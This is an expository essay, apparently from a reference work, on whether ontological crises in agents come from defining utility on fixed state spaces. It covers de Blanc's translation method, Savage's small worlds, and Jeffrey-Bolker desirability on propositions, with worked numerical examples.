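# Are ontological crises an artifact of utility functions defined on fixed states?

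## What an ontological crisis is, and what it would mean for the formalism to cause it

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world with another, but its goal is still defined in terms of the old model. In this literature, an agent is any person or thing that acts to reach a goal, and its ontology is the set of things, properties and possibilities it uses to model the world. Once the ontology changes, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and until the agent gives it one, the agent cannot tell which plans would serve the goal. The topic falls between decision theory, which studies how rational choice depends on beliefs and desires, and agent foundations, a field close to AI research that studies what a rational agent is when the agent is itself a limited part of the world it reasons about.

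The usual source for the term is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), published by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. De Blanc imagines an agent that understands the world through classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Because temperature depends on how atoms move, the agent's goal is defined as a condition on their movement. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined objects nor basic ingredients of the world. Its new model may not include them at all. In that case, the agent can no longer apply its goal as defined, even though the region itself has not changed.

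The problem here may lie more in the choice to write the goal as a condition on atoms than in the goal itself. Examining this possibility takes a few concepts from decision theory.

### States, utilities and propositions

Suppose de Blanc's agent controls a heater and must decide in the evening whether to run it overnight. A state is a description of how the world might be, complete in every respect the model covers, so exactly one state is the actual one. The state space is the set of all states, and in this example it has only two, a cold night and a mild one. An outcome is what results from an action in a given state. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or directly to each state, with higher numbers for better ones. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in something, between 0 and 1.

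| | Cold night (credence 0.7) | Mild night (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | room at target temperature: 10 | room too warm: 4 |
| Heater off | room too cold: 0 | room at target temperature: 10 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities in each possible state, weighted by the agent's credence in that state. Running the heater has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Leaving it off has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so an agent that maximises expected utility runs the heater.

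The layout follows the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, Savage separated an agent's beliefs, which are about states, from its desires, which are for outcomes. De Blanc's agents are simpler, because their utility function applies directly to the model's states. A state in the classical model would then be far more detailed than "cold night". It would specify the position and velocity of every atom, and finding its utility would mean computing a temperature from them.

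A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the night is cold". Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and probability theorists call much the same thing an event. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not", which means that combining or negating its members always gives another member. For example, "the night is cold" and "the heater runs" give four combinations (cold with the heater on, cold with it off, and so on). Joining these with "or" in every possible way gives sixteen propositions, including one that cannot be true and one that cannot be false.

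A partition of a proposition is a set of mutually exclusive ways for it to be true, one of which must hold if the proposition does. "The heater runs" has a partition into "the heater runs on a cold night" and "the heater runs on a mild night", and the figure of 8.2 is the average over those two. The cold nights could be divided further into dry and damp ones, and those again by the strength of the wind. In some algebras this division ends at propositions so specific that each describes a complete state, while in others, called atomless, it never ends. A utility function on states assigns numbers to complete states, so it needs this finest level to exist. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that assigns numbers to propositions at every level and doesn't need a finest one.

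### Ordinary learning and the loss of a model

Agents often change their minds without an ontological crisis. If a forecast lowers the agent's credence in a cold night below 0.375, leaving the heater off becomes the better choice. The credences at the top of the table change, but the columns, rows and utilities stay the same.

In de Blanc's example, the utility function takes classical states as inputs, but the agent's new model consists of quantum states, for which the function has no values. The cryptographer Wei Dai gives a cruder version in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, using a world model of everyday objects and a utility function over that model. A prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, so the new input causes an error that crashes the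 robot.

De Blanc remarks that people go through ontological crises too, and the most often cited example is the loss of a religious belief. Dai doubts that losing faith in God is such a crisis, or at least a severe one, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and inert matter differs little from the same world without the gods. In terms of the table, the believer already had a column for "there is no God", and only their credence in it has risen.

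Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, considers a harder case in *The Pointers Problem* (2021). In his example, people try to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and they explain honesty, diligence and even the wrongness of killing relatives by what the ghosts would want. One of them then learns that there are no ghosts. Demski sees no special difficulty if this person's existing beliefs and values already determine how to go on without ghosts, which is close to Dai's point. The case is difficult if the person would not know how to go on, or would not trust their first reaction. They might drop the talk of ghosts and keep the values. They might discard everything that the ghosts had justified, which would leave physical pleasure, beauty and some of their dancing. Or they might be more selective and try to work out which values would have developed anyway and which ones the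 belief in ghosts had distorted.

Dai seems right about many losses of faith. But setting the number of ghosts to zero does not help someone who could already describe a world without ghosts and still has no settled view of what matters in it, and so no utilities for it that they would stand by. If this counts as an ontological crisis, and Demski treats it as central, then at least one kind of crisis does not come from a missing state.

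### The thesis

The thesis examined here is that ontological crises arise from defining utility on a fixed state space, rather than from valuing things in a changing world model. They would then be an artifact in the same way as Greenland's huge size on a Mercator map, which another projection removes. One could test the thesis by keeping the agent, its concerns and its discovery the same, and changing only the mathematics the theorist uses to describe its preferences. If the thesis is true, the crisis should disappear without the theorist having slipped in an answer to the question that troubled the agent.

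Human experience gives the thesis some informal support. People heated their houses before quantum mechanics and kept heating them afterwards, and probably few physicists questioned whether warmth was still worth having. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, offers an explanation. Everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so human values can survive a change in the low-level model. If de Blanc's agent had wanted the room to be warm, rather than the atoms to move in a certain way, the new physics might have left its goal unchanged.

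This supports only part of the thesis, though. A footnote in *Embedded Agency* leaves open what happens to values when the high level itself shifts, and the believer in ghosts is in roughly that position. The level at which an agent states its goal is also independent of the formalism it uses, since a utility function can be defined over two coarse states, "warm room" and "cold room", and propositions can be about atoms. Dai's robot had a high-level utility function, defined over coins and furniture, and it still crashed because the prankster's model did not include coins. The thesis therefore needs a separate argument that propositions help in a way that a sensible choice of level alone would not.

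De Blanc kept utility on states and looked for a translation between the old state space and the new one. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues that agents should basically attach value to propositions rather than to complete worlds. The essay covers more than ontological crises. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explicitly connects it to them in a review, where she agrees that the problem of ontology is real but replies that moving to propositions is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it.

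### Three questions for any formalism

Talk of "solving" ontological crises runs together several things that a formalism might achieve, and three questions help to keep them apart.

The old value may be undefined after the change, as it is for Dai's robot, whose program halts. This is the most visible failure and the easiest to repair, since a programmer can always assign a number to inputs the function did not cover. If the designer of the heating agent adds a rule that any state without fundamental atoms has utility 0, the function has a value for every quantum state and the error message disappears.

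Under the designer's new rule, the utility function no longer guides choice. Once the agent is certain of quantum mechanics, running the heater and leaving it off both have an expected utility of 0, on cold nights and mild ones alike. *Ontology Identification*, an article about how one might specify a machine that fills the universe with diamond, describes a subtler case. The machine's designers count diamond in terms of classical carbon atoms and allow the machine to consider only universes made of classical atoms. When the machine receives quantum evidence, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer built of atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. Its goal has a value in every universe it can conceive of, but it now acts for the sake of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do in the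 actual universe. The article adds that an agent that gives no credence to any universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes and is indifferent between them.

Even a better-designed diamond machine has trouble determining whether its value is still the same after its model changes. Suppose it counts as diamond any carbon atom bound to four other carbon atoms, and then discovers that atoms have nuclei. It could take "carbon" to mean any nucleus with six protons, or it could also require six neutrons, which would exclude carbon-14, a heavier variety with two more neutrons and the same chemical bonds. Both readings are defined and can guide choice, but the old model had no neutrons in it, so nothing in the old utility function favours one over the other. *Ontology Identification* concludes that settling such a case is itself a decision about values, and compares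 it to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once one describes persons by the parts and abilities of their brains.

It is unclear what would make the new value the same as the old one. We might require it to agree with the old verdicts or to follow the old reasons for them, but these requirements can conflict. Once the believer in ghosts stops believing in them, they can keep the old verdict by staying honest, or follow the old reason and give up honesty because nobody is left to be pleased by it.

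Decision theory in its usual form offers little help in judging whether an agent has kept the same preferences through a change of ontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as concerned with how an agent's attitudes cohere, and as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. An agent that cared about temperature on Monday and humidity on Tuesday could satisfy every axiom on both days. A proof that an agent's preferences are coherent after a change of ontology can therefore show that they are defined and guide choice without showing that they are the preferences the agent had before.

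## How the problem arises when utility is defined on fixed states

### Translating a utility function into a new model

De Blanc also proposed a way to carry an agent's utility function U, defined on the states of an old model O₀, into a new model O₁. The details show how much an agent has to add when its utility function takes states as inputs.

The basic idea is to find a function φ that maps each state of O₁ to a state of O₀. The agent can then give a new state the utility of its old counterpart, so the new utility function is U∘φ. A new state often has no single counterpart, so φ is stochastic. It maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. If O₀ has four states and O₁ has five, φ is a table of probabilities with four rows and five columns, and each column adds up to 1.

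De Blanc explains how to choose φ only for finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step, the agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. For each motor symbol x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of reaching each state from each state. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

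He then sets three conditions on φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match every state with its counterpart. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to doing so. The last condition matters most in practice. He supports it by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model.

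To measure how well a given φ works, he uses bisimulation, a concept from computer science in which two systems can each simulate the other. This takes a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse. Suppose the agent wants to predict what action x will do in the new model. It can apply T₁ˣ directly, or it can translate its current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the translation is good, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ gives nearly the same prediction as T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will perceive, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

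Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all possible results i. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q gives less probability to results that are likely under p. For two matrices, D(P‖Q) adds up the divergences between corresponding columns. The procedure looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

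Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description, because those in his displayed formula multiply matrices of incompatible sizes.

### The corridor

He tried the procedure on a small example. An agent believes it is standing in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. It can perceive whether it is at the left end, at the right end or between them, but cannot tell the two middle cells apart. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

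Most people would probably say that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc agrees, though he allows that with some stretching one might tell it to stop a step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought. He searched for φ by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. Different starting points led to different local optima, and the best of ten runs produced this map:

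| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility under U∘φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the two corridors correspond, and so do the cells next to them. The new middle cell has no counterpart, and φ splits it almost equally between the old second and third cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is the intuitive answer.

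The map is still far from perfect, as the middle cell shows. In the new model, an agent that moves right from cell 3 always reaches cell 4. The detour through the old model puts the agent in old cell 2 or old cell 3 with a probability of about one half each, and moving right takes it to old cell 3 or old cell 4. The map φ⁻¹ then sends old cell 3 mostly to new cell 4 (0.715) and partly to new cell 3 (0.283), and it sends old cell 4 to new cell 5. The agent is therefore predicted to reach new cell 4 with a probability of only 0.36, and new cell 5 with a probability of about 0.50. No choice of maps could remove this error entirely, because the old model has too few states to represent five positions. De Blanc observes that an agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover it, which is true of the end cells, but new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of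 only 0.276. None of this affects the agent's goal, since the errors fall mostly on cells with the same utility.

Goals other than reaching the right end would have tested the procedure harder, because the right end has its own sensor symbol and any map that preserves perception has to match the two right ends. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same φ would have given new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.496. An agent that wanted to be as far to the right as possible, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, would end up with 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. A step at either end of the corridor would then add about twice as much utility as a step near the middle. Equal steps of 0.75 would be just as well defined, and nothing in the old utility function rules them out.

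U is also absent from the quantity that the procedure minimises. The map depends only on how the two models behave, so agents that share the models get the same map, whatever they want and why they want it. In the old model, the right end was both the end of the corridor and the cell three steps from the left end. Suppose one agent went there because the door is at the end, and another because a charger is three steps from the left end. In the new model, the first should go to cell 5 and the second to cell 4. But both agents have the same old utility function, so the procedure translates it the same way for both.

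### Limits and objections

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he wants to open the discussion. The method covers only a certain class of models and becomes computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with different time steps, and agents that gain new sensors or motors.

The procedure depends on the assumption of fixed sensors and motors because the corridor is symmetrical. If the meanings of the symbols were also in doubt, a map that reversed the corridor would score exactly as well and would send the agent to the left end. The procedure is also far from able to handle the motivating example, the move from classical to quantum physics. It is unclear whether two such different models would have nearly the same structure. If they did not, a search of this kind would still return the best-scoring map, however badly it scored.

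In a 2011 online discussion of de Blanc's paper, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions about the choice of ontology were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if one swaps the true distribution and the approximation. The smaller of two quibbles in a 2013 forum post is that an agent should rarely need to construct φ, because the evidence that leads it to a new model usually also suggests how the models correspond. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities and also gave a rule for combining them under that limit. This seems right for much of physics, where a new theory has to explain why the old one worked. It is less help to the believer in ghosts, who learns nothing about what should replace the ghosts.

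The larger quibble is that U∘φ may be well defined and still not be what the agent wants. For example, an agent might know of ten positions on a line and prefer higher ones, then discover that each position consists of ten finer ones. If φ maps every fine position to the coarse one that contains it, the translated utility is a step function. The agent doesn't care where it is within a group of ten, but gains a whole unit of utility by crossing a boundary that has no significance in the new model. A utility that rises smoothly seems more faithful to the original goal. The post suggests considering all the utility functions whose average over each group equals the old value, and choosing among them by further preferences, such as for smooth, symmetrical or simple functions.

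A stochastic φ can smooth the staircase, as it does for the middle cell of the corridor. But the objection still holds, because many different functions agree with the old utilities on average, and an agent that prefers the smooth one is using a preference that its old utility function did not contain.

### States, outcomes and acts

The formalism that economists mostly use gives a more elaborate account of what an agent values. Savage (1972; revised from the 1954 edition) treats states and outcomes as in the heater example and, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defines an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In his best-known example, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelet, and you must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten.

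| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The theory treats an act as just its row in the table. Savage's representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences between acts meet seven conditions, those preferences can be described by a probability P for events and a utility u for outcomes. Of two acts, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility, which for an act f is the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s. The preferences determine P uniquely, and they determine u except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

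Savage considers the objection that people may not know what an act would lead to in a given state, such as whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. He answers by combining the two conditions of the egg with the two possible answers to that question, which gives four states. This solution works for any question that the person can already ask. Savage thought it obvious that it works in general, but a change of ontology brings questions that the person could not have asked before, and nobody can add states for those in advance.

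### How specific an outcome has to be

Savage's theorem requires that an outcome be equally good in every state. Without this condition, choices would not reveal a person's credences. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry might think rain more likely, or might have more use for the prize in the rain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a choice between buying cocoa and buying lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold, so "I drink lemonade" is too vague to be an outcome. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and if it also matters who shares the drink, the outcome has to include that. In general, an outcome must be specific in every way that matters to its value.

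An agent can only meet this requirement for distinctions it can draw. Someone who has never heard of allergies cannot mention them when describing a drink. Once they learn about allergies, they find that "lemonade in hot weather" was never specific enough, because they had assigned one utility to cases they now value very differently. The requirement therefore assumes that the agent's ontology already contains every distinction it will ever care about.

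More specific outcomes create another difficulty. Savage assumes that the person has preferences over all acts, which are functions from states to outcomes, including those that nobody could carry out. *Great Expectations. Part I*, a paper on generalised forms of expected utility, calls this "a rather strong assumption" but notes that his theorem needs it. If the states specify the weather and "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, some act assigns that outcome to a cold day, and the person has to rank it. Adding detail to the outcomes creates more of these contradictory acts.

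*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) concentrates on constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. A constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. In another of their examples, a traveller has to consider arriving by plane in the state in which the airline has cancelled the flight. People can perhaps imagine such outcomes, but the theory also requires them to rank these alongside real possibilities. Gaifman and Liu point out that several writers, including Glenn Shafer and James Joyce, had already noticed the difficulty. They then prove that, at least for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, the theory needs only two constant acts between which the agent is not indifferent, rather than one for every outcome. This makes the theory more realistic, but the states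 and outcomes are still fixed.

### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory describes a person who makes only one decision: they consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in light of every possible state of the world, and choose one. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, since people cannot even plan a picnic that way. In practice, people use small worlds, which are limited models suited to a particular decision. You get a small world from a larger one by ignoring distinctions between states. If you care only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of your small world. In the world of all twelve eggs, the same sentence covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 different states.

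Ignoring distinctions between states also affects the outcomes. Savage describes Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes. But the value of the convertible depends on whether he will manage to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on future illness and inflation. In the grand world, the most detailed model, buying the convertible is an act with different results in different states. An outcome in the coarse model is an uncertain prospect in the finer one. Savage adds that an outcome in the strict sense is an idealisation that we can perhaps never approximate well.

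This raises the question of when a person can rely on a small world. Savage calls a small world that satisfies his axioms a microcosm if it yields the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world, and a pseudo-microcosm if it may yield different ones. He proves that the utilities always agree, in the sense that the expected utility of each small-world outcome in the grand world serves as its utility in the small world, but the probabilities may differ.

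An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Jones can choose one of two free tickets. One wins a convertible if the coming summer is dry, and the other wins it if the summer is wet. The convertible has a utility of 9 if Jones gets his holiday and 1 if he does not, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. The holiday is more likely in a dry summer.

| | Dry, holiday | Dry, no holiday | Wet, holiday | Wet, no holiday |
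|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's credence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the convertible | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The dry ticket has an expected utility of 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and the wet ticket has 0.1 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4. Jones chooses the dry ticket even though his credence in a dry summer is only 0.4, because the car is worth more to him if the summer is dry.

Suppose an economist describes the same preferences in a small world with only two weather states, "dry" and "wet", and only two outcomes, "convertible" and "nothing". This model leaves out holidays, so the convertible has a single utility, its average of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. For the dry ticket to be worth 2.8, the probability of a dry summer must be 2.8/4.2 = 2/3, and for the wet ticket to be worth 1.4, the probability of a wet summer must be 1/3. These probabilities add up to 1, and the economist can use them to predict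 correctly what Jones will choose whenever the convertible is the prize. (The axioms also require infinitely many states, but a series of coin tosses unrelated to the weather would supply them without changing the figures.) But the model implies that Jones thinks a dry summer is more likely, when he actually thinks a wet one is.

Savage gives the general formula. Let g and h be two small-world outcomes, with h the better one, and let E stand for expected utility in the grand world. The small-world probability of an event B is then

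Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Q(B) equals the grand-world probability P(B) only if h's average advantage over g is the same when B is true as it is overall. For Jones, the convertible's average advantage is 7 in a dry summer and about 2.3 in a wet one.

A different prize could expose the discrepancy. If the tickets paid a sum of money with a utility of 3 in all four detailed states, the dry ticket would be worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the wet one 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so Jones would switch to the wet ticket. Under one of the axioms, the size or kind of a prize should not affect which event a person prefers to bet on, so a small world that included both the car and the money would violate it. Savage notes that two outcomes whose value is really constant would be enough to ensure that a small world satisfying the axioms has the right probabilities. But he concedes that to use the idea of such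 an outcome is to take the grand world "pretty seriously". Money would not obviously qualify, given what he says about illness and inflation.

He thought a small world would rarely mislead anyone in this way. The numbers on tickets drawn from a drum, for example, normally have nothing to do with how much a car is worth. Still, he found no test that a person could apply without detailed knowledge of the grand world, and he saw this as a reason for caution. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), he told the economist Robert Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the difficulties with state-independent utilities.

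We can calculate 4.2 from 9 and 1 because we have both models of Jones's choice. An agent that starts with the small world and only later thinks about holidays has to go in the other direction, and it cannot determine from 4.2 which values to adopt. With the same credences, utilities of 3 with the holiday and 5 without it would also average 4.2. A map like de Blanc's would give the convertible 4.2 with or without the holiday, because the old model does not distinguish the two cases.

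The agent may also have to change its credences. Suppose it adopted the detailed model but kept the small-world probability of 2/3 for a dry summer. If offered the tickets that pay money, it would choose the one for a dry summer, while Jones, whose credence is 0.4, rightly chooses the one for a wet summer. The small-world probability was higher because it included part of the convertible's extra value in dry summers. Changing models can therefore require an agent to revise its beliefs and values together, even when all its old concepts still make sense.

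### A domain fixed before inquiry

*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that many economists have ignored the restriction to small worlds. As Binmore reads the theory, a person in a small world has already considered every piece of information they might receive and adjusted their judgements until they are all consistent, so when information arrives they only have to update their probabilities by the standard rule. He considers this preparation impossible in science, where "we cannot even guess what future state spaces may be thought reasonable". His example is Newton, whom nobody would fault for not asking whether speeds near that of light add in the ordinary way.

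Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that small worlds are frameworks people construct to judge probability and utility. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. This casts some doubt on the idea that there is already a grand world against which the small one can be corrected. If Shafer is right, Jones may not have utilities of 9 and 1 until he has thought about his decision in those terms.

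A theory can keep states and outcomes while allowing them to change. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) gives the agent a different set of states and outcomes in each context, depending on what the agent is aware of. Its axioms imply that when awareness changes, the probabilities of events the agent still recognises stay in the same ratios. The utilities of outcomes it still recognises may change, but only by a change of zero point and unit. This extension of Savage's theory counts against the view that anyone who uses states must use a single fixed set of them. However, the rules do not determine the utility of a new outcome, and they cannot relate the old utilities to the new ones if no old outcome survives. Dietrich also assumes an underlying set of objective states and outcomes, which the theorist can describe even when the agent cannot.

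De Blanc and Savage, by contrast, fix the domain of the utility function before the inquiry that may change it. In practice, de Blanc would have a programmer translate the utility function into every model the agent might adopt before switching the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, but the programmer would need to know all the possible models. In Savage's theory, the outcomes must include from the start every distinction that will matter later. Learning can shift probability between states, but it cannot add a state or show that an outcome was described too vaguely.

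The domain could be fixed in advance without building it from complete states. Savage remarks in a footnote that it would be more general and elegant not to require a small world to have states. One could instead describe it as a Boolean algebra of events inside the larger algebra of grand-world events. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory assigns value to the members of such an algebra and needs no finest level of description, but someone still has to decide which propositions the algebra contains.

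## How Jeffrey and Bolker define value on propositions

Savage's examples of outcomes include a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that how much you want such a swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp. How bad a swim with cramp would be depends on how likely you think you are to drown, and so on. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might have a value that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Jeffrey's theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), does not use outcomes whose value is independent of belief.

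In this theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in a single Boolean algebra. The agent assigns a credence and a desirability to each proposition, whether it is "the night is cold", "the room is at the target temperature" or "I run the heater". Acts differ from other propositions only in that the agent can make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a possible weakness, because the agent assesses its own options as if it were looking at someone else. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online post about agents as parts of the physical world, treats it as an advantage, because the agent can have beliefs about its own choices and future beliefs in the same algebra as its beliefs about the weather.

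### The desirability equation

Desirabilities do not add up the way probabilities do. The textbook chapter *Utility* gives the example of a picnic that will take place in one of three parks. If you would be equally pleased with Alder Park and Buckeye Park, the news that it will be in one or the other is just as good as the news that it will be in Alder Park, not twice as good. If you prefer Alder Park, the value of "Alder or Buckeye" should lie between the values of the two parks, closer to that of the park you think more likely.

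Jeffrey's equation makes this precise. If p₁, p₂ and so on form a partition of p, then

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

P(pᵢ | p) is the agent's credence in pᵢ given that p is true, which equals P(pᵢ)/P(p). The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. Weighting by the unconditional credences P(pᵢ) would give every unlikely proposition a value near 0, but people can care about going to a picnic site even if they don't expect to go there.

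Suppose the agent with the heater also cares whether the night is dry or damp. The table gives the agent's credence in each kind of night, given that the heater runs, and the desirability of running the heater on each.

| | Dry night | Damp night |
|---|---|---|
| Cold night | credence 0.5, desirability 12 | credence 0.2, desirability 5 |
| Mild night | credence 0.1, desirability 6 | credence 0.2, desirability 3 |

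We can evaluate "the heater runs" by splitting it into cases by temperature. Running the heater has a desirability of (0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 5)/0.7 = 10 on a cold night and (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 3)/0.3 = 4 on a mild one. These are the figures from the original table, and their weighted average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Splitting by humidity instead gives 11 for a dry night and 4 for a damp one, and the weighted average is still 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.2.

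The agreement is no accident. Let the pᵢ and the qⱼ be two finite partitions of p, and let rᵢⱼ be the proposition that pᵢ and qⱼ are both true, leaving out any combination that is impossible. For each i, the rᵢⱼ form a partition of pᵢ, so the equation applies to pᵢ as well. Substituting the result into the equation for p gives

Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Des(rᵢⱼ) × P(rᵢⱼ | pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Des(rᵢⱼ) × P(rᵢⱼ | p).

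The last step holds because the probability of rᵢⱼ given pᵢ, times the probability of pᵢ given p, is the probability of rᵢⱼ given p. Starting from the qⱼ leads to the same double sum, so both partitions give p the same desirability.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks every reasonable theory of rational choice must have it, because people only ever face small-world decisions. Savage's formula lacks it. Jones's ticket for a dry summer was worth 2.8, but Savage's formula gives 1.68 if we use his actual credence of 0.4 in a dry summer and the convertible's average utility of 4.2. Jeffrey's equation instead uses the desirability of "Jones wins the convertible and the summer is dry", which is 7, and gives 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Jones can leave holidays out of his calculation and still get the right answer with his real credences,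 provided he can judge how good the car would be in a dry summer.

That proviso matters for an agent whose model changes. The proof assumes that the agent has already valued the pᵢ and the qⱼ in accordance with the equation. It shows that values at different levels of detail can be consistent, but a coarse value does not determine the finer ones, as with Jones's convertible.

### Why there is no ultimate utility underneath

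The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Jeffrey, unlike Savage, does not distinguish the utility of an outcome from the expected utility of an act, because the pᵢ in his equation can themselves be uncertain prospects. The 12 for a cold, dry night may be an average over still nights and windy ones, just as the 8.2 is an average over the four kinds of night in the table. Both numbers are desirabilities in the same sense, and they differ only in that the calculation happens to start from the 12 and end at the 8.2.

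A proposition's desirability can therefore change when the agent's credences change, even if the agent has not reconsidered what it cares about. *Utility* gives the example of Hans, who is convinced that there is a ghost in his attic and wants it to be quiet tonight, although he would much rather have no ghost at all. On the chapter's definition, someone wants a proposition to be true if it is more desirable to them than its negation. To add figures to the example, let the desirability be 10 for no ghost, 5 for a quiet ghost and 0 for a noisy one, and let Hans's credences be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The negation of "there is a quiet ghost" then has a desirability of (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0)/0.5 = 2, which is less than 5, so Hans wants there to be a quiet ghost. If his credence in there being no ghost rises to 0.8, with 0.1 for each kind of ghost, and the desirabilities of the three cases stay the same,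 the negation's desirability rises to about 8.9 and he no longer wants there to be a quiet ghost.

Some desires may not depend on beliefs. If all you care about is being free of pain, then being free of pain is equally good however it comes about, so no change in your credences will affect its value. Jeffrey's theory allows such propositions but does not require them or treat them differently from others, whereas Savage needs an outcome whose value is fixed before he can calculate anything.

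### The axioms

The equation takes credences and desirabilities as given. To justify using these numbers, Jeffrey and Bolker start from preferences between propositions and give four axioms under which those preferences can be described numerically. Joyce reads a preference for A over B to mean that the agent would rather learn that A is true than that B is.

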